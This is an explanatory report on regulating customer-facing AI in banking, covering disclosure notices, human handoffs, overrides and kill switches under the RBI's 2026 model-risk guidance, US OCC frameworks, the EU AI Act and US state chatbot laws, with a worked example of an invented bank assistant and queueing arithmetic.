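# AI disclosure, human override and kill switches in banking and other regulated services

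## What the safeguards are and why regulators ask for them

Banks, insurers and other regulated firms use AI systems to answer customers' questions, make decisions about customers and, more recently, carry out transactions for them. Customer-facing AI is any such system that communicates with customers directly or acts on their accounts. Regulators who allow it tend to ask for some mix of four safeguards. Disclosure means telling customers they are dealing with AI and what its limits are. A handoff transfers a customer from the AI to a member of staff. An override is a person's power to reject, change or reverse one output or decision of the AI. A kill switch is a control that lets an authorised person quickly deactivate the system or part of it.

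In June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank and banking supervisor, included all four safeguards in its draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*. The draft gives each of them a line or two. The RBI issued the final version on 3 December. US bank regulators, by contrast, left the newest kinds of AI out of their own revised guidance in April.

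### What the AI does and who answers for it

Software already approves and prices loans, scores borrowers, looks for fraud and replies to customers in banking apps, according to ThePrint's *A human firmly in the loop* (2026). In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, counts customer service, payments and credit decisions among the normal business uses of AI that its examiners may have to assess.

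The damage an error can do depends on how the system is used. A system that only answers questions can misinform a customer, while one that makes decisions can deny a loan to someone who qualifies. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out actions such as making a payment as well as producing text, can send money to the wrong place before anyone checks. The OCC therefore suggests rating a system by the consequences of its failure and how much power the bank has given it, with little weight on how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

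In a speech reported in IANS's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026), Swaminathan J., a deputy governor of the RBI, described the move from systems that recommend decisions to systems that initiate actions, and asked whether accountability stays as clear when machines gain autonomy.

On paper, at least, a bank remains responsible for what its AI does. The bank holds the licence, the customer's money and the contract with the customer, and none of these passes to the software or its vendor. Paragraph 8 of the RBI draft makes a regulated firm accountable for the outcomes of every model it uses, whether it built or bought the model. A bank that buys a model must validate it independently, even if the vendor has certified it, and should secure audit and exit rights in the contract. Sanjay Malhotra, the RBI's governor, told bankers in August that final accountability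 for a decision lies with the bank and not with the algorithm (Raj, 2026, *RBI Governor on AI Adoption*). The OCC takes a similar position. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, though its speed and opacity can make a breach harder to detect.

If the bank is accountable for everything anyway, a regulator could let it choose its own safeguards. Some officials lean that way, at least about keeping a human in the loop, where a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, put overall accountability ahead of this safeguard.

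The main case for naming particular safeguards, as well as holding firms liable, is that liability compensates customers only after the harm, and mainly those who realise that something went wrong and complain. A customer who does not know that an AI system turned down their request has less reason to ask for a person to review it. A faulty system also repeats its mistake for as long as nobody can stop it. The RBI holds the firm accountable and also lists the controls it expects to find.

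### An invented bank assistant

A calculation with invented numbers helps show how the safeguards differ. Suppose a bank runs an AI assistant in its app.

The assistant handles 2,000 conversations an hour. Customers ask for a person in 5% of them, which makes 100 requests an hour. The bank has 12 staff to take these requests, and each request takes 6 minutes, so the team can handle 120 an hour. If the share of customers asking for a person rose to 6%, the team would have no spare capacity.

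The assistant is also an agent. It carries out 200 account actions an hour, or one every 18 seconds, such as payments, transfers and card blocks.

### What each safeguard can and cannot prevent

An AI system can give one customer a wrong answer, make a wrong decision about one customer, or repeat a fault across thousands of customers, and no single safeguard deals with all three kinds of failure.

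Disclosure doesn't directly prevent any of these problems, because the AI produces the same output whether or not the customer knows where it came from. But it may change what the customer does. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a customer that closing a savings account early is free. A customer who knows that the answer came from AI, and that it can get fees wrong, might check the terms first, while one who thinks a bank employee wrote it probably won't. Disclosure also makes the handoff easier to use, since customers have to know they are dealing with a machine before they can ask for a person instead.

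A handoff can help a customer who has had a wrong answer or decision, but only if the customer notices the problem and asks for one. In the invented bank, 1,900 of the 2,000 conversations each hour never reach a person, and some of those customers will have left satisfied with a wrong answer. Handoffs can also help the bank find faults in the system, because staff who hear the same odd complaint five times in a morning may be the first to realise that something is wrong. But if staff can see the AI's decision and have no power to change it, they can offer the customer little beyond an apology.

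That power is the override, which works on wrong decisions one at a time. European Union law also gives customers a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions. The timing of an override depends on where the bank puts the person. A human in the loop can stop a wrong payment before it leaves the account. A human on the loop monitors the system and steps in when needed, so some wrong payments will go out first. For the second arrangement, the OCC looks for both the authority and the "practical ability to intervene", in Morrison Foerster's summary. The practical ability is harder to provide than the authority at one action every 18 seconds. Either arrangement can also fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without applying one's own judgement.

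Human overrides can't keep up with a repeated fault. If a software update made the hypothetical assistant send every payment or transfer to the wrong account and block the wrong cards, all 200 of its actions an hour would be wrong. If reversing each one took as long as a conversation, 12 people doing nothing else could reverse 120 an hour. The backlog would grow by 80 an hour until somebody turned the assistant off.

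A kill switch should be judged by its time to stop, measured from the start of the fault to the end of its effects. At the invented bank, each minute adds about 33 conversations and three or four account actions, which comes to about 1,000 conversations and 100 actions in half an hour. The European Union's AI Act has its own stop-button rule for high-risk systems.

A kill switch is a blunt tool, though, and would not be used for one wrong answer to one customer. It does not correct answers the assistant has already given or recover any money, and it may leave in-flight actions, which the AI has begun but not completed, in an uncertain state. It also stops the good service along with the bad. The invented bank would have to redirect 2,000 conversations an hour, with enough staff for only 120 of them. A usable switch therefore needs a fallback, the service that replaces the AI while it is off.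 It often makes sense to have graduated controls as well, which are steps short of a full stop, such as slowing the system down or removing its power to make payments while it keeps answering questions.

### The Reserve Bank of India's draft

The RBI released its draft on 24 June 2026 and took comments until 24 July. In its press release, the RBI (2026) listed 11 kinds of regulated firm, from commercial banks to credit information companies, and explained that the use of models had spread well beyond lending, the subject of an earlier draft from 2024. The new draft uses "model" broadly enough to include a spreadsheet if a bank uses it to set lending rates. Most of the text concerns how banks choose, test, approve and retire models, and the four safeguards are near the end, in paragraphs 59 to 63.

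Paragraph 59 covers models that deal with customers or other outside users. The RBI asks for extra security for these models, for instance against prompt injection (crafted inputs that make a system misbehave). It also asks for "appropriate disclosures and warnings" that users are interacting with an AI-based system, and about the system's limitations. Customers should also be able to switch to human assistance on request. The RBI does not specify when or how prominently the disclosure should appear. It also sets no limit on how long a customer may wait for a person, so a bank with a two-hour queue could argue that it had provided the option.

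Paragraph 60 turns to human oversight and applies to AI models generally, including those that no customer ever meets. The RBI lists three things that a firm's controls should include:

- human-in-command arrangements, with human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop as examples;
- "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements";
- periodic human review of outputs and decisions, to find anomalies.

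The middle item made headlines. ThePrint described it as a kill switch in every AI system that lets a human shut down a faulty model at once, which goes a little further than the RBI's wording. The RBI sets no deadline for stopping a system and does not specify who may stop it. The word "appropriate" also qualifies the whole list, which leaves room to argue that a minor tool needs something simpler. The word "suspension" matters more than the coverage suggested, because a pause is milder than deactivation and a bank is more likely to use it.

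Under paragraph 61, human oversight should take account of automation bias, over-reliance on model outputs and decision fatigue. Under paragraph 62, the staff involved should understand how the model works and be able to challenge it, override it or escalate a concern. In paragraph 63, the RBI asks firms to review their oversight periodically, looking at interventions, overrides, incidents and near misses. The RBI does not say so, but a bank has to record its overrides in order to review them.

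The fallback appears much earlier in the document, in paragraph 43, as part of business continuity planning for all models, with manual work, substitution and back-up arrangements as examples. The document doesn't link the fallback to the kill switch, so a bank could comply with each paragraph separately and find out only when it uses the switch that its back-up can't handle the workload.

### The final guidance and the force of "should"

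The RBI issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026), a short news report from the same day, describes a text that follows the draft closely on accountability, independent validation, board-level approval of high-risk models and yearly review of risk ratings. On the four safeguards the comparison looks like this:

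| Safeguard | June draft | Final guidance, as EconoTimes describes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, and its limitations (59) | No mention |
| Handoff | Let the customer switch to a person on request (59) | No mention |
| Override | Mechanisms to override, and staff able to use them (60, 62) | People can intervene and override |
| Kill switch | Suspension or deactivation, "including kill-switch arrangements" (60) | People can suspend or deactivate; no use of the term "kill switch" |

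The power to switch a system off therefore survived. Whether the words "kill-switch arrangements" also survived is unconfirmed, since a reporter may have paraphrased them. The two blanks in the table are weak evidence that the RBI dropped the customer-service provisions, because a brief article about risk management could easily omit them. If the kill-switch phrase was dropped, a bank's duties would change little, because a kill switch is mostly a mechanism that lets a person deactivate an AI system, though the speed that the phrase implies might be lost.

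Nearly every provision in the draft uses "should", and the draft contains no penalties. The RBI wrote in paragraph 3 that the guidance is "intended to assist" firms, and in paragraph 5 that its Directions, which are its binding instruments, prevail wherever the two conflict. In the press release it called the contents "broad regulatory expectations", which is probably the right way to read "should". On that reading, a bank without a kill switch would not be breaking a rule in the guidance, but its supervisor would expect an explanation. The RBI recommends safeguards but states accountability without a "should". Under paragraph 8 a firm "is accountable" for the outcomes of its models, and paragraph 45 repeats the point for models that come from third parties.

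### Objections to the draft

Dhruv Garg, a lawyer who founded the Indian Governance and Policy Project, welcomed the draft but told ThePrint that it left too much to each bank. Firms sort their own models into risk tiers, which determine how closely they validate and monitor each model and who must approve it. Garg wanted the RBI to classify lending and underwriting algorithms as high-risk at every firm, and to set common tests for explainability and for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from a model's training data. Otherwise, Garg warned, there would be compliance gaps and firms would follow different practices.

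The draft covers small co-operative banks as well as the largest lenders, and a single detailed standard would suit few of them. That is a better reason for flexibility in validation methods than in customer safeguards. It is hard to see why a customer's chance of reaching a person should depend on how the bank has filled in its own risk register. EconoTimes' account of the final version mentions the factors a firm should weigh when it sets a tier, but no minimum that applies to all firms.

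Agents raise a different difficulty, and the draft never mentions them. The RBI defines a model as something that takes inputs, processes them and produces results for use in operations and decisions. The closest the draft comes to covering agents is paragraph 52, which says a firm rating an AI model should consider how much autonomy it gives to the model's outputs. That works well for a credit score but less well for the invented assistant, because the firm has to decide which actions the assistant may take, up to what amount, on whose instruction, and what happens to a half-finished payment when someone stops it. Periodic review of outputs, one of the controls in paragraph 60, finds a bad payment only after the money has gone.

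Swaminathan raised two of these open questions in a speech that the RBI published four days after the final guidance. If a customer asks an AI assistant to analyse a month's spending, does that authorise it to move funds? And how can a bank's monitoring tell a payment that the customer wanted from one that an agent made with the customer's genuine credentials? IANS reported no answers to either question. A kill switch inside the bank would not help much with an agent that the customer brings. The RBI's "Stop Switch" is a separate control that the customer operates. EconoTimes noted that further AI-specific requirements may follow, with no timetable.

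### The US exclusion

In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on model risk, the core of which dated from 2011. The new guidance excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI because, according to the OCC (2026), these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC said in its news release that the agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

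The US agencies also narrowed the definition of "model". The summary *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* lists simple arithmetic and fixed rule-based processes among the things that no longer count, and notes that the guidance sets no enforceable standards. The RBI covers both the rate-setting spreadsheet and the chatbot, while the US agencies cover only the statistical models that fall between them in complexity, leaving out chatbots and spreadsheets that only do arithmetic.

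Banks still need controls for the tools the guidance excludes. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out that they should choose these controls through their broader risk management and governance, and that the agencies plan a request for information on how banks use AI. The agencies' reason for the exclusion has some merit. Traditional model validation works best on a model that stays the same between tests and gives the same output for the same input. A generative model may do neither, particularly if the vendor keeps updating it.

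But banks are deploying these systems now, and the tools the agencies left out are the ones that talk to customers and move their money. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the job falls to every existing department, from procurement to internal audit. It proposes testing whether a bank could name the individual accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

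The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI in general, taken from a presidential executive order, and does not imply that the systems are more intelligent than people. The framework is meant mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance omits, and it covers human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls, suspension and fallback processes. In a footnote, the OCC discloses that it used AI to help prepare the document and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

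The framework's wording is weaker than the RBI's. It says that a bank "may" document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and continue operating, for its more consequential or autonomous systems. Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks. An Indian supervisor and an OCC examiner could both ask the invented bank how a person would deactivate its assistant, but the Indian supervisor could cite a published expectation that someone can, while the OCC examiner could cite only a list of considerations.

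## Telling customers they are dealing with AI

Disclosure looks like the easiest of the four safeguards to build, and many jurisdictions already require it by law. The Reserve Bank of India's draft has a one-sentence disclosure provision that doesn't specify the timing or wording, which largely determine whether a customer notices the disclosure.

The European Union has gone much further. Article 50 of its AI Act requires chatbots and similar systems to tell people they are interacting with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines answer many of the practical questions that the RBI left open, and most of their advice would suit a bank anywhere.

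### Designing the notice

A notice has to come early enough to affect what the customer does. Article 50 requires it by the first interaction at the latest. The guidelines are a little inconsistent about whether to repeat it. According to one passage, a single prominent notice before a person's first interaction is enough in most cases, but another calls for a notice at the start of a session. Repeating the notice each session is more cautious and adds only one line of text per conversation, so it is probably the better choice for a bank.

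The Commission accepts a plain statement such as "You are interacting with an AI system", but lists several disclosures that are not enough on their own. Calling the system an "assistant" is too vague, since people can be assistants too. "Services on this website use AI" doesn't tell customers whether AI is answering them. "This system uses LLMs" names a technology (large language models, which most current chatbots use) and leaves customers to work out that they aren't dealing with a person. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough because few people read them.

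Deciding how often to repeat the notice is harder. A customer may forget a notice that appears once, but stops noticing one that appears constantly, which the Commission calls "banner blindness". It expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, insurance and complaints handling. The system should also identify itself whenever a customer asks what it is or seems confused about it. An agent should do so at key steps, such as when the customer authorises an action.

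The invented bank's figures show why the placement of reminders matters. If the bank showed a notice at the start of each conversation and another before each account action, customers would see 2,200 notices an hour. If it attached one to every reply instead, at ten replies per conversation, they would see 20,000 an hour, and very few would appear when the customer had something to decide.

Callers cannot see a label, so a phone system has to say at the start of the call that it is AI. The Commission suggests reminders during longer calls, especially after an interruption or when the system changes role, for example from answering questions to taking a payment instruction. A distinctive tone can help but is not enough without a spoken disclosure.

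Article 50 requires firms to disclose only that the system is AI. The RBI draft also asks them to tell users about the system's limitations, which is more useful and harder to do well. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is true, but it doesn't help customers decide which answers to check. A bank that has tested its assistant should know which subjects it gets wrong most often and can name them. If the system is an agent, customers also need to know what actions it can take.

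Here is a weak notice for the invented bank's assistant:

> Hi, I'm Maya, your digital assistant! Some services in this app use AI. See our terms for details.

And an adequate one:

> You are chatting with an AI system, not a member of staff. It can make payments and transfers and block cards for you. It sometimes gets fees and account terms wrong, so check the fee list before you act on an answer about charges. To reach a member of staff, type "person" at any time.

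A customer could reasonably conclude from the weak notice that Maya is a person whose bank uses AI elsewhere, though a compliance department might defend the notice because it mentions AI. The adequate notice is longer, which is a drawback on a small screen, but the bank could shorten it by moving the sentence about fees to conversations where fees come up. Before a payment, the bank could use a second notice to tell the customer that the AI system is about to send the money and to ask them to check the name and amount.

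### When AI drafts and a person sends

Many firms have staff send replies that AI has drafted. Under the Commission's guidelines, these replies need no notice if staff have properly reviewed them and are the customer's main contact. It is not enough that someone could step in. The reasoning seems to be that once an employee has read and approved a message, it counts as the employee's own.

The exemption depends on the quality of the review. If the invented bank dropped its notice and had its 12 staff approve everything the assistant wrote, each would have about 22 seconds per conversation at 2,000 conversations an hour, even if they did nothing else. That would hardly be a proper review, and automation bias would make it worse. However, AI drafting with real review is quite feasible for the 100 conversations an hour that already go to staff.

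### The European rule

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. It did not delay the chatbot notice, which has been required since 2 August 2026, including for systems already in use before then. The Omnibus also gave existing generative systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. This is a separate duty and does not inform customers, because only software can read the marks.

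The duty to inform falls on the provider, meaning the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds an assistant and runs it under its own name is therefore the provider. If the bank uses a vendor's finished product, the duty may rest with the vendor, but the bank still has an interest in checking that customers are informed, because its own customers would be misled if they weren't.

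A provider can omit the notice where the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It also excludes systems open to the general public where vulnerable people might not recognise the AI. A retail bank has elderly customers and customers with disabilities, so it should assume that it needs a notice. A bank also cannot use the Act's law-enforcement exception for an AI hotline on which customers report fraud. Fines for breaking Article 50 go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

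### US state laws

The United States has no equivalent national rule for chatbots, but federal law on deceptive business practices calls for disclosure where a chatbot's presence is unexpected and likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does (DLA Piper, *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise*, 2026). Several states have added their own rules, which differ in timing and in what triggers the duty to disclose.

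| Rule | What triggers the duty | When the notice must appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 50 | Direct interaction with a person, unless the AI is obvious | By the first interaction |
| Maine | A reasonable consumer could take the chatbot for a human | Not specified |
| New Jersey | A bot takes part in selling or advertising merchandise or real estate | At the start |
| California, commercial bots | Intent to mislead people about the bot's identity in order to deceive them into a transaction | Not specified |
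| Utah, general rule | The customer clearly asks whether it is AI | When the customer asks |
| Utah, licensed occupations | High-risk interactions, such as medical or financial advice | Before a written exchange, or at the start of a spoken one |

The California rule for commercial bots is the weakest of these for an ordinary bank. A prosecutor would have to prove both an intent to mislead and the purpose of misleading, and under *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as reproduced by Public.Law, anyone who discloses the bot is not liable. A violation is much easier to prove in Maine. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) makes a violation an unfair trade practice, and DLA Piper notes that a plaintiff need not show that the chatbot fooled anyone.

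The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts the collection of financial data as high-risk, but it requires unprompted notice that a customer is dealing with AI only from individuals in occupations that the state's Department of Commerce licenses or certifies. A bank's own assistant probably falls under the general rule, which requires disclosure only if the customer asks. Banks still have a reason to disclose without being asked, because a firm is safe from enforcement if its AI identifies itself clearly at the outset and throughout the interaction. An opening line alone would not meet that standard, but adding a permanent label beside the text box should.

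Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect, although many guides still describe it. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, which starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, including those on loans and insurance. It excludes chatbots that only provide information. A firm must give notice before using a covered system, which can be a prominent public notice or a link. It must also explain an adverse outcome within 30 days.

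So under this law, a Coloradan would get two notices if an algorithm helped to reject their loan application, but none if they asked a chatbot about overdraft fees. That seems a sensible priority, because a chat window at least gives customers a reason to suspect AI. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* describes a survey of more than 4,000 US adults in which two-thirds did not realise that AI was already making financial decisions about them.

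States have been stricter with companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or other relationships. The law firm ZwillGen counts six states with laws requiring a repeat notice every three hours of continued use. Many companion laws exempt customer-service bots, according to Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. But a bank whose assistant remembers personal details and chats about a customer's worries should check whether the laws' definitions cover it.

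The federal government may yet shorten this list. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's legislators calling a separate AI transparency bill "unfixable", according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*. The general law against deception would still apply whether or not the state laws survive.

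### California's rule for clinical messages

California has a more demanding rule for health care, in force since the start of 2025. *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), in the AGORA archive of AI laws, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's health. It sets the position of the notice for each channel:

- at the beginning of a letter or email;
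- throughout an online chat or a video;
- aloud at both the start and the end of an audio message or call.

The message must also include clear instructions for contacting a human health care provider or another appropriate person. This requirement is the part most worth copying, because a patient who learns that AI wrote a worrying message about a test result will probably want to talk to someone, and the instructions save them from searching for a phone number. The bill does not address how quickly anyone must answer.

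Like the EU, California exempts AI drafts that a person has checked, but it requires that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The rule also exempts administrative matters such as billing and appointments. Most of what a bank's assistant does would count as administrative by that standard. The distinction is at best a rough guide to the stakes, since a wrong answer about a bill can cost a patient money.

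### What disclosure does to sales

The main commercial argument against early disclosure rests on an experiment that predates modern language models. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset* (Sisodiya, 2025), a student's coursework on the same data, describes the calls as short scripted offers of a 24-hour renewal promotion. The data include how much each customer had borrowed from the company.

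Proficient workers called one of the six groups of customers, and inexperienced workers called another. A chatbot called the other four, which differed only in when it disclosed that it was a chatbot: at the start, after the conversation, after the customer had decided whether to buy, or never.

When the chatbot did not say it was AI, it sold as well as the proficient workers and four times as well as the inexperienced ones. When it said so at the start, the purchase rate fell by 79.7%, so it would have made about 20 sales for every 100 it made without disclosure.

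Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They rated the bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script. Luo and colleagues attributed this reaction to prejudice against machines rather than to the bot's performance. The effect was weaker among customers who had used AI before and when the bot identified itself later.

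Delaying the notice is no longer an option in the EU, where it must come by the first interaction. The other remedy, prior experience with AI, suggests that the penalty may have shrunk, because far more people have now used AI. An unsolicited sales call is also about the worst setting in which to disclose AI. A customer who opens a banking app to ask about a card wants an answer, and has less reason to leave on learning that AI will provide it. I would expect a fall much smaller than 80% there, but the experiment can't confirm that.

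A newer study, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), found a much smaller effect in the same direction. In a field experiment, a voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform, about freight orders. When the chatbot disclosed its identity at the start, drivers were around 11% less likely to respond. Answering a dispatcher is very different from renewing a loan, so the gap between 80% and 11% does not show that people have grown used to AI. The calls also took place no later than 2022, so this experiment too is weak evidence about current voice assistants.

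Xu and colleagues also made the chatbot sound more human by adding interjections and filler words. This raised response rates, conversation length and drivers' stated willingness to accept an order by 5.6% to 26.9%, depending on the measure. A firm that has to disclose therefore has a reason to follow the notice with a humanlike voice that helps customers forget it. Reminding customers that they are dealing with AI partly addresses this problem.

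Evidence on trust in AI agents is less direct. In the Consumer Reports survey, about a third of respondents were comfortable letting an agent move money between their own accounts to avoid a fee, and 15% were comfortable letting one apply for credit on their behalf. The questions were about hypothetical situations, and people often behave differently when a service is convenient, but the answers suggest that many customers would want to know before an agent acts.

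### Lost sales and ignored banners

Critics of mandatory notices can argue that they drive customers away and that customers ignore them. Both objections can be true, but they are unlikely to apply to the same notice at the same time. A spoken announcement at the start of a sales call is hard to miss, so the risk is lost sales, whereas a grey banner above a chat window loses few sales, mostly because few people read it.

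The lost sales are a weak reason for not telling customers they are dealing with AI. If most buyers change their minds when they learn that the seller is a machine, the fact matters to them, and that is close to the definition of a material fact in deception law. A firm that cited the 80% figure to justify hiding its chatbot would be supplying evidence against itself. Some customers may have turned down a useful offer out of prejudice, but nobody measured whether those who bought were better off, and it is not obvious that more people should renew a loan under a 24-hour deadline.

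The complaint that customers ignore banners is stronger. Neither experiment tested whether a notice helps customers catch wrong answers, so the claim that disclosure improves their judgement is plausible but unproven. A warning about fees, placed next to an answer about fees, has a better chance of helping than a general warning, which probably does little.

The case for disclosure is stronger when it gives customers something to do, such as asking for a person. A bank that writes a good notice also needs enough staff to handle the extra requests. If the adequate notice raised the share of the invented bank's customers who ask for staff from 5% to 7%, requests would rise from 100 to 140 an hour. The team can handle 120, so the queue would grow by 20 every hour.

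### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A notice does not move responsibility from the firm to the customer. The clearest example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim about an airline ticket decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought tickets there and back at the normal price, applied within the 90 days, and spent months trying to get a partial refund. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words",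 but the airline did not pay.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

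Both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, but this did not help Air Canada's defence. A warning about the chatbot's limits might have helped more, since the claim depended on reasonable reliance on what the chatbot said. But Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Telling customers to check the fee list may save some of them from a mistake, but a bank would be unwise to count on that warning as a legal defence.

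The decision has limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it does not come from a court, and Air Canada argued its case poorly, relying on contract terms that it never produced. The Utah Code contains a similar principle. A firm that breaks the consumer protection laws its regulator enforces cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act.

On the day of the first booking, Moffatt also spoke by phone to an Air Canada representative, who quoted a bereavement fare of about C$380 each way. The tribunal had no evidence that the representative said anything about applying after travel. Moffatt already had an answer on that from the chatbot, and so had little reason to ask the representative.

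## Giving customers a route to a person

The notice tells customers that they can ask for a person. The handoff then requires the bank to recognise that a customer needs a person, choose the right one, pass on the information the AI already has, manage the wait and finish with someone who can settle the matter. Doing any of these steps badly can waste the work done on the others.

### From request to resolution

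A customer who types "person" is easy to recognise. The assistant can ask one question to choose the right team, but it should then stop trying to solve the problem itself. Customers get stuck when the bot answers the request with another menu that leads back to the bot. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) called these cycles "doom loops" in its 2023 report *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, which drew on customer complaints.

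Some customers need a person but don't ask for one. A message like "My husband died on Tuesday and his card is still paying for things" contains no request. Banks can catch such cases with software triggers based on signs of distress, fraud or bereavement in each message and on how often the assistant has failed to help. The CFPB warned that a customer who disputes a payment may be using a legal right without naming it, and that a bank whose chatbot fails to notice may break the law.

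Triggers also produce false alarms. If they wrongly sent 1% of the invented bank's 2,000 hourly conversations to staff, that would add 20 requests to the usual 100 and use up the team's capacity of 120. The bank would do better to set each trigger's sensitivity separately than to make them all less sensitive. It can tolerate many false alarms about fraud, because a missed case may empty an account, but fewer about mild annoyance.

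Routing can also fail for more mundane reasons. A bereaved customer may reach the general queue, explain everything, and then learn that another team handles deaths. Or the right team may close at six, although the assistant is available all night. In fraud cases, the assistant should offer to block the card before it puts the customer in a queue, since it can already do so and a thief could use the card during the wait.

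The person who takes over the conversation needs the transcript, the checks the customer has passed, and a list of what the assistant has done, including any action still in progress. Without that list, they might repeat a payment the assistant has already sent. A short AI summary saves reading time but may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the handoff, so staff should be able to see the original messages too.

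Asking a customer who has logged in to the app to prove their identity again wastes time, but the person logged in could be a thief holding the customer's unlocked phone. A sensible compromise is to show staff which checks the customer passed and when, and have them add another only for riskier requests, such as changing the phone number that receives security codes.

While customers wait for a person, the bank can tell them roughly how long it will take, offer to call them back, and keep their place if they close the app. Many chat systems instead end the session after a few minutes of silence, so customers can lose their place because of the bank's delay.

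Even a quick and well-informed handoff achieves little if the person who takes over can only repeat what the bot said. In the Air Canada case, a representative admitted that the chatbot had misled Jake Moffatt, but the airline still didn't pay. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, states the requirement in a heading, "Your refund needs someone who can approve it". A bank could let front-line staff refund fees up to a fixed amount, reverse the assistant's card blocks, correct its mistakes, and refer anything larger to a named colleague. Someone reviewing an automated refusal of credit must also be able to question the model's output.

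### The arithmetic of waiting

The invented bank's 12 staff can handle 120 requests an hour and receive an average of 100. Customers still sometimes wait because requests arrive at random, and several can come at once. Call centres often estimate the wait with the Erlang C formula.

The formula needs two quantities:

- *c* is the number of staff, here 12.
- *a* is the workload, meaning requests per hour multiplied by the length of each in hours. Here it is 100 × 0.1 = 10, so the requests would keep ten people busy all the time.

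The chance that a customer has to wait is then

> P(wait) = W ÷ (S + W)

where W = (*a*^*c* ÷ *c*!) × *c* ÷ (*c* − *a*), and S is the sum of *a*^*k* ÷ *k*! for every whole number *k* from 0 to *c* − 1. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Roughly speaking, W represents the situations in which all the staff are busy and S those in which at least one is free.

For the invented bank, W is about 12,526 and S about 15,348, so P(wait) is 12,526 ÷ 27,874, or 45%. The mean wait, counting customers who don't wait at all, is P(wait) times the handling time, divided by (*c* − *a*). That gives 0.45 × 6 minutes ÷ 2, or about 81 seconds.

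Small changes make a large difference when the team is this busy:

| Requests an hour | Staff | Minutes per request | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Still waiting after 3 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 12 | 6 | 45% | 81 seconds | 17% |
| 100 | 13 | 6 | 29% | 34 seconds | 6% |
| 100 | 14 | 6 | 17% | 16 seconds | 2% |
| 110 | 12 | 6 | 69% | 4 minutes 10 seconds | 42% |
| 100 | 12 | 7 | 89% | 19 minutes | 77% |
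| 200 | 12 | 6 | Certain, eventually | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

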